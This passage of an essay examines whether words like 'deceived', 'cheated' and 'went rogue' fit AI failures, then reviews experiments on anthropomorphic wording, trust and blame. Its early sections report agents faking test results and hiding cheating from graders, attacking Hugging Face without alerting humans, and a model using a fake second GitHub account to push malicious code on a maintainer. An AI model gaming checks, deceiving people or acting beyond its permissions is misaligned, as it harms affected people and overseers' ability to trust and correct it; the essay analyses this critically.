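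Plain technical language can mislead too. Newport (2026) explained in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that an agent swarm is better described as a "prompt management strategy", in which one program splits a job into parts and sends each part to a model. Ordinary coding tools work this way, but the agents at OpenAI had separate tasks and had found their own way to communicate. Newport later added a clarification because the explanation had given the wrong impression of how the Hugging Face attack began.

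### The case against human terms

Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, set out the objections to Patel's wording at length. The argument has three premises:

1. Words such as "wanted", "felt" and "sacrificed" assert that a machine has inner states.
2. The evidence does not show that it has them.
3. The words move blame from the company to the machine.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* gives journalists similar advice. It quotes Associated Press guidance that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The agency tells reporters to describe a system's function and performance, and to say who made it and whom it might affect.

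Some human terms imply more about inner states than others. "Delighted" implies that the AI feels something, while "cheated" mostly describes conduct that breaks rules. Even the critics use some human terms. Olson writes that OpenAI's agents "deceived their human overseers", and the *Columbia Journalism Review* column likens them to a child with "a ton of motivation" who has learned how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. Neither writer suggests that the agents were conscious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that it was "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such language.

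The evidence that AI models have feelings is poor. One agent wrote "gut says" while deciding whether to end its run, but models learn from human writing, which is full of such phrases. A chain of thought is also an imperfect record of what produced an action. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

The evidence for something like beliefs and goals is better, since it does not depend on accepting statements in the logs as true. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face even though most of them already had the correct code. That is hard to explain unless they were acting on the assumption that the code was not enough. OpenAI writes that they "believed" this, and the word is useful because it identifies the mistake that kept the attack going. The Associated Press's rule would exclude, or at least discourage,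 both "believed" and "delighted".

Patel's essay uses many human terms and still criticizes OpenAI harshly. It calls the company's training "sloppy" and its grading program "lazy", and complains that no independent party had investigated the takeover of OpenAI's own computers. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that whether to describe AI in human terms is unrelated to who is to blame. If overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, people would hold OpenAI responsible without having to deny that interns have minds.

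The comparison with interns shows that describing agents in human terms does not logically excuse a company. But interns can share the blame, and a reader who thinks of the agents as interns may partly blame the agents. Olson's third premise is a prediction about readers, so it needs evidence from readers.

### Defining deception by behaviour

Researchers who want to keep the word "deception" can define it without mentioning experience. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues counted a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues had proposed a stricter definition in 2023. On their account, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe. They define the two mental words by what the agent would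 do in different circumstances:

- **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it had observed it to be false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends an effect if it acts in order to bring that effect about. One can check by supposing that the effect would happen anyway. If the agent would then have no reason to prefer that action, it was acting for the sake of the effect.

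An invented legal citation usually fails this test, because nothing else the chatbot does suggests that it treats the case as nonexistent. Some of the ExploitGym agents come much closer to passing. Patel reports that METR and Redwood found obvious signs of faked work in at least 7% of the transcripts they examined. The faked work made it look as though an agent had solved an exercise properly. In other messages, the agents discussed how to hide the cheating, so they were not treating the faked work as real. If they would not have faked the work when a grader was certain to pass them anyway, then they faked it to mislead the grader.

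One objection is that behavioural definitions of deception are too broad. Adrian de Wynter built a simple neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II*. In a paper quoted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, de Wynter argues that anything built in a sufficiently powerful medium, even LEGO, could show the human-like attributes that researchers find in language models, so their conclusions could be wrong. This is a serious problem for someone who infers moral understanding from a model's behaviour, but less of a problem for a behavioural definition of deception. If a LEGO machine faked its records whenever an inspector was due, calling it "deceptive" would be a useful warning to the inspector.

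A second difficulty is that readers do not see the definition. Researchers can explain in a technical report that "deceived" implies nothing about experience, but a headline cannot include that explanation, so its readers will probably take the word in its everyday sense. The earlier complaint that researchers benefit from the human meaning of "hallucination" while relying on a technical one applies here too.

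### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended mental language more generally. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, they assume it will work as its maker intended, as they do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

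Someone playing chess against a computer cannot follow its electronics from move to move, so they have to predict its moves by treating it as having beliefs and desires, such as wanting to protect its king. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if it reliably predicts a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way. People who find that claim too strong can still accept the method as a way of making predictions.

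Goedecke applies this defence to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents divided up work, argued, refused requests and gave up their own chances for the group. None of this would surprise people who think of agents as broadly human-like, but people who think of them as ordinary programs need a separate explanation for each behaviour.

But it is easier to explain behaviour afterwards than to predict it. Patel had recently told Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the METR and Redwood report, that he doubted a story of this kind because he could not see why agents with different tasks would join a conspiracy, or why none of them would report it. Those doubts would be sensible if the agents were people, but many agents did join, and METR and Redwood found that none tried to alert a human, even among those that had noted that the attack was unethical.

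Taking the intentional stance does not require attributing human wants to the agents, though. Roon observed that misaligned models are "obsessed with the Scorer". If so, we would expect agents to keep working on a grading check they had only read about, long after a person would have handed in the answer and stopped. "They were trying to satisfy a grader" is an intentional description and fits the incident better than a story about comrades founding a civilization. Goedecke's argument supports attributing goals to the agents more strongly than it supports assuming that those goals resemble ours.

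Explaining some facts also requires the design stance. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company added the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. Someone who considered only what the model "wanted" would have had little reason to expect such a large drop.

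### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a harder case for both sides, because it involved false statements to a real person. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

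Willison quotes the institute's description of the worst case. Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It then created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse the request. The maintainer refused. Pinsent Masons reports that the institute said it had not previously seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person, unprompted, in the real world.

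The second account clearly meets a behavioural definition of deception. The agent had created both accounts, and the endorsement was useful only if the maintainer believed that it came from somebody else. "The agent generated text that included an endorsement" would be true but would leave out why the maintainer was in danger.

The agent may not have treated the maintainer as real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not yet know when the agent "understood it was taking real world action". If the agent thought everything was a simulation, it would be closer to a bluffing poker player than to a fraudster. This is plausible because Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation.

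But even a bluff is meant to deceive. The plan depended on the maintainer's false belief either way, so the uncertainty affects how serious the agent's conduct was more than whether "deception" is the right word.

Deception in one test is also a limited guide to what a model will do elsewhere. When a person invents a false identity to trick a stranger, others learn something about that person's character and become wary in general. A model's conduct may not carry over between settings in the same way. Roon noted that a normally helpful model can become "deeply misaligned in certain domains". The institute's account supports saying that Mythos 5 acted deceptively in this test, but it doesn't show that the model is dishonest when it answers tax questions or helps with homework.

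### Three questions about a word

People who argue about these words are often answering different questions. A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2026) observes that it has become harder to tell whether a human term is a convenience for prediction, a scientific claim or marketing. A word for an AI failure can do well in one respect and badly in another, so it helps to ask separately whether it helps predict behaviour, whether it implies experience, and whether it shows who is responsible.

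| Word | Does it predict behaviour? | Does it imply experience? | Does it show who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheated** | Fairly well in tests, where the agent may look for other shortcuts | Hardly | No, it leaves out whoever set and supervised the test |
| **Lied, deceived** | To some extent in similar situations, less reliably in others | Not on a behavioural definition, though readers may infer it | No, it names only the machine |
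| **Schemed** | Only if the agent pursues a hidden goal across situations | It implies planning more than feeling | No, and it may suggest that nobody could have noticed |
| **Went rogue** | Poorly, since it reveals only that nobody approved the action | Slightly, through the idea of rebellion | No, and it may suggest that the controls were adequate |
| **Bravely sacrificed itself** | Partly, since some agents did give up their own runs | Yes | No |

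"Cheated" is the easiest word to defend because researchers can count attempts to cheat. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model attempted to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently do so more or less often. The institute concludes that training substantially influences how much a model cheats, so developers can try to reduce cheating by changing the training. "Schemed" needs much more evidence, including signs that the agent hid a goal and kept pursuing it when circumstances changed. The ExploitGym agents hid their cheating and persisted over several days, so the word is more defensible there than in the blackmail test, provided that their goal was passing the test and not some larger plan.

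None of these words indicates who was responsible, and a different verb wouldn't either. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some of the safeguards against misuse. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the experiment was reasonable, but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Anthropic had trained the model that took most of the actions. The sentence "Mythos 5 deceived a programmer" omits all of this. A reporter could keep the verb and add the context: "Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to deceive a programmer during a test that the UK AI Security Institute had connected to the internet and was not adequately monitoring."

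## Whether human terms make people trust an AI system more

Words like "deceived" and "cheated" describe AI systems that have failed, but companies and reporters also describe working systems in human terms, for example when they write that an app "understands" its users. Critics warn that such wording leads people to rely on software more than they should. Their claim is about first impressions, before users know of any mistake the system has made, and not about whether people trust a human-like system again after an error.

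### Choosing between two products

Inie and colleagues tested the claim with 16 fictional products in eight pairs of the same kind, such as two drones or two legal tools. They wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product, both under 80 words. In the human-like version, a restaurant app called re-Commender "understands your dining preferences" and "remembers your previous ratings and habits". In the plain version, it "creates a model of your dining inclinations" and "stores" the ratings.

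Each participant saw all eight pairs of products, with one product in each pair described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, and had to choose one. The two questions were which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use (personal trust) and which would give better output for its users in general. In the first study, 333 people answered both questions. In the second, 307 answered only the personal trust question and 314 answered only the other, for a total of 954 people across both studies.

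For personal trust, participants chose products with human-like descriptions 2,544 times and products with plain ones 2,441 times, or 51% against 49%. If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven (p = .14). Human-like wording raised a product's chance of being chosen by about two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to +5. This analysis treats all the choices as independent, although each participant made eight. The result for output quality was almost the same, with 2,529 choices against 2,439. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, at least for short descriptions of unfamiliar products.

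The researchers also changed the type of human wording used for each product between the studies, and the preference for human-like descriptions stayed with the products rather than the wording. In the first study, recommendation apps and personal assistants were described as thinking or knowing things, and these human-like versions won 56.5% of the personal-trust choices. In the second study, the researchers used the thinking words for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the share fell to 49.8%. The recommendation apps and assistants were now described as "collecting" and "picking" things, and their human-like versions still won 55%. The first study alone could have been misread as evidence that words such as "understands" build trust.

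Across both studies, recommendation apps and personal assistants were the clearest exceptions to the overall result (p = .004 for each pair). When re-Commender had the human-like description, 70% of participants chose it over a stock-picking app, compared with 58% when it had the plain one. The difference is substantial, but Inie and colleagues did not predict it, and they ran many tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in 20 is significant even when there is no real effect. The two studies included 32 tests of single product pairs, so one or two false positives were likely, and five tests were significant. The two exceptions would still be significant after a correction for testing eight pairs, so they may well be real, but someone would need to repeat the test with new apps of the same kinds to confirm them.

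Another reported exception is an artefact of unequal group sizes. Inie and colleagues write that people preferred the plain description of Judy, a tool for juries, but the human-like description of its rival, JurisDecide. Everyone who saw the plain Judy also saw the human-like JurisDecide. In the personal-trust data, 346 people saw that combination and 274 saw the reverse, which raised the counts for both the plain Judy and the human-like JurisDecide. After allowing for this, 50% chose Judy when its description was plain and 47% when it was human-like, a difference that could easily be chance.

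The results by age are also weak. Inie and colleagues compared choices by gender, age, social and economic status, education and computer knowledge, and only age showed a significant association. People aged 61 to 65 favoured human-like descriptions in 81 of their 120 personal-trust choices. But those choices came from only 15 people, who made eight each, and the statistical test treated the choices as if they were independent. Participants over 65 leaned towards human-like wording in the first study and against it in the second. Inie and colleagues rightly decline to generalise from groups this small.

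The forced choice shows which of two products people trust more, but not whether they trust either. Some participants wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils, and others decided by the stakes, preferring an app that handles hobbies to one that handles money. The plain wording also sometimes hid that a product used AI. One participant trusted the plain version of an email assistant "more than any AI", apparently without realising that "automatic pattern matching" described AI. If readers who dislike AI favoured the plain versions for this reason, their choices could have cancelled out a gain in trust among other readers.

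### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

Some philosophers argue that people should call machines reliable but not trustworthy, because trust assumes goodwill and a machine has none. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested whether the choice of word affects users. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them to judge three scenarios in which AI assists drivers.

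The label made no detectable difference to these judgements. On a five-point scale, average confidence in driving with the system was 3.42 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.50 in the "reliable" group. Ratings of the AI's accountability and blameworthiness did not differ significantly either.

A questionnaire about accepting the technology gave slightly different results. Participants in the "trustworthy" group agreed more strongly that automotive AI cares about people's well-being (p = .003) and that it would be easy to learn to use (p = .048). They did not rate it as more competent, and they were no more willing to use it. Because the questionnaire had eight items, the ease-of-use result could easily be due to chance, but the well-being result is stronger.

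But the "trustworthy" guidelines included a statement that such AI "should care about ethical norms". Participants who agreed that AI cares about people may have been repeating what they had just read, as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the word "trustworthy" from the effect of its definition. Even with this statement in the guidelines, the label did not make people more confident in the system.

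### Videos about companions, tools and machines

Changing a few words may be too little to change anyone's mind. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) used a stronger treatment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. The companion video presented the models as social partners that could connect with people, the tool video showed everyday uses such as summarising text, and the machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of the videos or none.

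The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models. Participants rated how much language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 among those who had watched the video and 2.40 among everyone else. Viewers gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating its content. Their average rating for emotional capacities was still near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers did not come to think that language models have feelings.

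Trust was highest after the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, even though the companion video increased mind attribution the most. The other two groups were in between. People who watched the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted than people who saw no video. This may be because these videos taught them something useful.

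Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 new participants to see whether the videos changed behaviour. Participants watched a video or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contained the claims that Jamaica had completely banned diving at the sunken city of Port Royal and that licensed companies ran diving trips there.

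The companion video again increased mind attribution, but the videos did not significantly change how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 77% after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% with no video.

The machine video did have a narrower effect. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched this video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. They still agreed with 87% of its consistent answers, so they had not become suspicious of everything it said. Learning that a model predicts one word after another gives people a reason to watch for contradictions. If that explains the result, the effect came from the information in the video, and removing human words from a text would not reproduce it.

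Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because people can agree with an answer they would have given anyway. Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), probably because many of the wrong answers matched what they already believed. The videos also differed in much more than wording, so the experiments show the effect of whole messages about AI, not of single verbs.

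### A voice, a name and the word "I"

Features built into a system have produced somewhat clearer effects. In a 2014 experiment, Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a simulated self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) tested two such features in a simulated language model with 2,165 American adults. Participants sent it 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the answers, while others also heard them in a computer-generated voice. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

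Participants who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate, although the answers were identical apart from the voice. Critics worry about this kind of unearned trust, but the effect was limited. The voice did not raise ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness. It also had no general effect on how risky people thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or on whether they would check the answer elsewhere.

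The word "I" had no overall effect on how human-like the system seemed or how much people trusted it, but it did affect ratings on two topics. With "I", people rated answers about medications as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" may make the system sound like an expert on medications but like someone giving a personal opinion on careers. This explanation would need its own test.

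Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same two features on 1,530 American adults from four generations. The voice again made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, and the use of "I" again had no general effect. Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, gave lower ratings for human-likeness, trust and accuracy than older people did, but the researchers found no sign that the voice affected any generation more than another. The two studies used very similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different kinds of experiment would be.

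People in the earlier studies sent prepared questions and could not hold a conversation. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had people chat freely with a real chatbot, GPT-4o, about everyday subjects such as food. In the main experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each used one of four versions. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation by giving some versions a human name, informal language and uneven response times. They varied its sociability by instructing some versions to show warmth and ask friendly follow-up questions.

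The version with both sets of features scored about 0.4 points higher than the plainest version for human-likeness on a five-point scale. People also sent it more messages, but they did not rate it as more intelligent, competent or conscious.

To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The points they sent were tripled, and the chatbot could return some of them. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. Bayes factors in favour of no effect ranged from about 12 to 35, which is stronger evidence for no effect than a non-significant result alone.

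However, participants knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so the game measured whether they trusted it to share, not whether they trusted its answers. A person could reasonably keep their points and still follow the chatbot's advice about a recipe, so the result does not contradict the finding that a voice makes answers seem more accurate. The researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, but they have published their data.

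The average may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people who used a more human-like version reported more trust. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but little added warmth lowered reported trust. These results are exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three human-like versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five would look significant by chance alone. The results are a reason not to assume that a finding from the United States holds everywhere, but they don't establish how Brazilians or Japanese people in general respond.

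### Which mental capacities go with following advice

Believing that a chatbot can reason may affect trust differently from believing that it has feelings. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined which of these beliefs go with taking advice, in a study of 410 American adults. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer that they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants themselves. When it contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed.

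Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacities from 1 to 100. On average, they gave it 59 for intelligence, which included memory, planning and reasoning, and 12 for experience, which included happiness, fear and guilt. Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more, while those who attributed more experience to it followed its advice slightly less.

The researchers also asked people how likely they thought ChatGPT was to be conscious. Those who thought it more likely reported more trust in its advice in general, but they were no more likely to follow it. If the researchers had only asked about trust, they would have concluded that people who believe AI is conscious rely on it more.

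These are correlations, so they do not show that attributing intelligence to a system makes people follow its advice. People who have had good results from ChatGPT may both think it intelligent and take its advice. In the *Believing Anthropomorphism* experiment, for example, participants who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, but adding a voice made it seem more human-like without raising that trustworthiness rating. The population task was also purely factual, and Colombatto and colleagues note that a capacity for emotion might matter more when someone wants advice about a relationship.

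Chen and colleagues found a similar correlation. Participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotions had no clear link to agreement. This correlation is compatible with the finding that the companion video raised cognitive ratings but not agreement. The video raised those ratings by about half a point in the first experiment. Even if the whole correlation were causal, a rise of that size would increase agreement by only one or two percentage points, too little for the second experiment to detect reliably. Messages that make AI seem more human could therefore have a small effect on reliance that these studies missed, but probably not a large one.

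### Why wording and features may act differently

One likely reason is that people read a product description once but hear a voice throughout every answer. Limited exposure would also explain why "I" had so little effect, even though it is a feature of the system and not a description of it. The word appeared only in a stock opening that participants saw 20 times, and the researchers suspect that many stopped noticing it. The effect may therefore depend on how much human-like material people encounter, and not on whether it comes from a writer or a developer.

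People may also treat a description as someone else's claim and discount it if they think that person is selling something, but they experience a voice or a quick reply for themselves. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not, they mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly. Words such as "thinks" and "knows" may therefore describe qualities that people rarely consider while using a chatbot.

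A third possibility is that human-likeness increases trust only when it makes a system seem more competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues favour this explanation because people found their human-like chatbot no more competent and trusted it no more. The explanation also fits the results for "trustworthy" AI, which seemed more caring but no more capable. It fits the results for the voice less well, unless hearing an answer read fluently makes the speaker seem better informed.

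The contrast between wording and features is still uncertain because the studies measured different things. The clearest effect of a voice was on ratings of accuracy, which Inie and colleagues did not collect. They asked people to choose between products without seeing an answer from either one. None of these experiments varied both a system's description and its voice and measured the two effects in the same way.

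## Whether human terms move blame from the company to the machine

Critics of describing AI failures in human terms predict that a sentence such as "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" leads readers to blame the chatbot more and the company behind it less. These are separate predictions, because readers could blame the chatbot more without blaming the company any less.

### From candles to chatbots

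The prediction draws on research on how grammar affects the blame people assign to each other. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story in which a Mrs. Smith accidentally starts a restaurant fire. Some read that "she toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". Those who read the first version blamed her more (4.83 versus 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 versus $689).

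In a second experiment, students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs. Smith. Agent wording still added $153 to what they thought she should pay. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated both experiments with Americans and with Croatian students. The American results matched the originals. In Croatian, agent wording had a smaller effect on blame and no detectable effect on the payment, so the size of the effect may depend on the language.

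Fausey and Boroditsky's third experiment is more relevant to whether blame moves from one party to another. It concerned the 2004 Super Bowl, where the singer Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on live television. The 589 participants divided 100% of the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. When the text said that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" rather than that the bodice tore, his share rose from 30% to 39%. The extra blame came from chance, whose share fell from 43% to 34%, while Jackson's share did not change significantly. Participants also proposed fines for Timberlake, Jackson and the broadcaster, CBS, and the wording had no detectable effect on the fines for Jackson or CBS.

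People disagree about whether a chatbot, unlike Mrs. Smith, can be at fault. Petersen and Almor cite experiments in which readers assigned more responsibility to radon gas and to obesity when a text made the gas or the condition the grammatical agent, so the effect of grammar is not limited to people. But radon has no manufacturer, so those experiments cannot show whether a manufacturer would have received less blame.

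Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether wording affects blame or the reverse. Fausey and Boroditsky found that trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 ended in a guilty verdict more often when the record contained "broke it" (76%) than when it contained "it broke" (70%). But witnesses may have been more likely to say "broke it" when the defendant was guilty. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and described it in their own words, and those who thought the outcome was intentional used more agentive verbs. A reporter who writes that an AI "went rogue" may likewise have already decided that the AI was at fault.

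### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports the most direct test involving an AI failure. In the experiment, 122 students read that several people had gone to hospital and one had died after trying a dangerous home cure for a cold. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, "a recommendation for a dangerous home cure" was "generated by Dr A.I."

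Petersen and Almor conclude that agent wording led all participants to hold the company less responsible, and those with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible. They warn that such wording can cause even experienced people to "fail to hold AI companies accountable". But the average responsibility ratings, out of 100, hardly differed between the two versions, and the company's was slightly higher under agent wording:

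| Party | Agent wording (57 people) | Instrument wording (65 people) | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | 72.07 | 69.29 | +2.8 (−5.4 to +10.9) |
| **AI** | 49.89 | 49.14 | +0.8 (−11.8 to +13.3) |
| **Patients** | 42.82 | 42.09 | +0.7 (−8.6 to +10.1) |

The intervals, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, are wide. Agent wording could have lowered the company's responsibility rating by as much as five points or raised it by as much as ten. Petersen and Almor acknowledge that the averages did not differ, but they consider averages uninformative here because the ratings clustered at a few values. However, the medians also barely differed, at 72 and 71 for the company and 50 in both versions for the AI.

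The reported effect on the company comes from a statistical model that lets the effect of wording vary with a participant's experience of AI. A simplified version is:

rating = a + b × W + c × E + d × (W × E)

Here W is 1 for one wording and 0 for the other, and E is the participant's experience. The effect of wording on a participant is b + d × E, so the condition coefficient, b, is the effect on someone whose E is zero, not the average difference between the groups.

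Suppose that W is 1 for agent wording, b is −10 and d is 5. Agent wording would then lower the company's rating by ten points among people with an E of 0, make no difference at an E of 2, and raise the rating by ten points at an E of 4. If the participants were spread evenly over that range, the average difference would be zero, even though b is −10. (Petersen and Almor's model uses the order of the ratings and the logarithm of experience, but its coefficients have the same meaning.)

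Petersen and Almor also make two claims about the company model that cannot both be true given the signs of its coefficients. They write that agent wording reduced the company's responsibility at every level of experience and that this effect was stronger among more experienced people. But the condition coefficient is negative (z = −2.01) and the interaction, d, is positive (z = 2.42), so the effect of wording must weaken or reverse as experience increases.

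In Petersen and Almor's model of the AI's responsibility, the coefficients (z = −1.86 and 2.13) have the same pattern of signs as in their model of the company's responsibility. They report that less experienced participants held the AI *more* responsible under agent wording. If they coded the two wordings the same way in both models, these participants also held the company more responsible under agent wording, and any reduction in the company's responsibility occurred only among more experienced participants. This would fit the averages, but it is an inference from the published coefficients. The data are public, so other researchers could check it.

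Even the effect on less experienced participants is uncertain. The interaction in the AI model was only moderately significant (p = .032), and the researchers chose among several models for each of three outcomes, which makes such a result more likely to arise by chance. Most participants were first- and second-year students, and the median rating they gave their own experience with AI was 10 out of 100. In the researchers' graphs, "high experience" means any rating above the mean of about 20, and only 42 people gave one. An engineer who works with language models might respond quite differently.

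Petersen and Almor did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed, because they had no expected effect size. Instead, they checked whether their estimate had stabilized, and found that a measure of how well the AI model fitted the data had changed by less than 0.02 over the last 15 participants. This is weak evidence that the sample was large enough, since adding 15 people to a sample of 107 rarely changes an estimate much, even when the estimate is wrong. The measure also covered the whole model, including the strong relationship between experience and blame, not just the effect of wording. An experiment would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in the company's average rating.

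The experiment also used only one story, so the results may depend on its details. The two versions differ in more than grammar, since only the agent version calls the recommendation an error and only the instrument version refers to "the company's data". Both end with families preparing a large lawsuit against the company, so every reader learned that others were holding the company responsible. This may have reduced any effect of the earlier sentences.

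The quarter of participants with the least experience of AI gave it an average responsibility rating of 60, compared with 34 among the quarter with the most. This gap was much larger than any difference between the wordings. The two groups' ratings of the company were similar, at 70 and 66. People who blamed the AI more did not, on average, blame the company less.

### Credit for a computer-made portrait

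An earlier experiment found clearer effects of wording, though it was about art. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500. Christie's had said that the picture "was created by an artificial intelligence". All the money went to Obvious, the art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a young artist whose published code Obvious had apparently reused with small changes.

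In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based a story on this case and described the AI either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist itself. The picture in the story either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI and of several people, including the artist who trained and ran the program and the technologist who created the learning algorithm.

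When the AI was described as an agent, participants held it more responsible and the artist less responsible. They also held the technologist more responsible. When they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people, they likewise assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist. The effects of wording on the AI, the artist and the technologist did not differ significantly between good and bad outcomes.

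This is good evidence that a description can shift responsibility between people, but it only partly supports the critics. When the AI was described as an agent, readers held the person who used it less responsible and the person who built its algorithm more responsible. They may reason that someone who builds an artist has done more than someone who builds a paintbrush. If they think the same way about harmful chatbots, agent wording could increase blame for a developer while reducing it for a user. But the technologist in the story was an individual, and readers might judge a large company differently. The agent version also presented the AI as an artist with human characteristics, which is a much bigger change than replacing one verb.

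### What the AI did and who else was involved

People also assign blame according to what happened. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this with a story in which a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and it hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. In the first experiment, 50 people rated the AI as more blameworthy than the user (78.4 against 45 out of 100) and as more of a cause of the losses (80.4 against 42.2).

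The researchers then varied who chose the goal, who chose the method, and who else was involved. These are the average blame ratings:

| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 45 | 78 | not mentioned |
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
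| An AI asks for money, and Brown chooses to hack | 94 | 26 | not mentioned |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses to hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |

The AI's autonomy had a large effect on who was blamed. Brown received most of the blame when he ordered the crime, even though the AI carried it out. The AI received most of the blame when it chose the method, and its blame did not increase when it also chose the goal.

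But participants blamed the AI less than they blamed a person for the same actions. When the AI and Brown swapped roles, Brown received a blame rating of 94 for choosing to hack the bank, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same choice in the second experiment. An AI that only asked for money received 26, about half of Brown's earlier rating for the same request.

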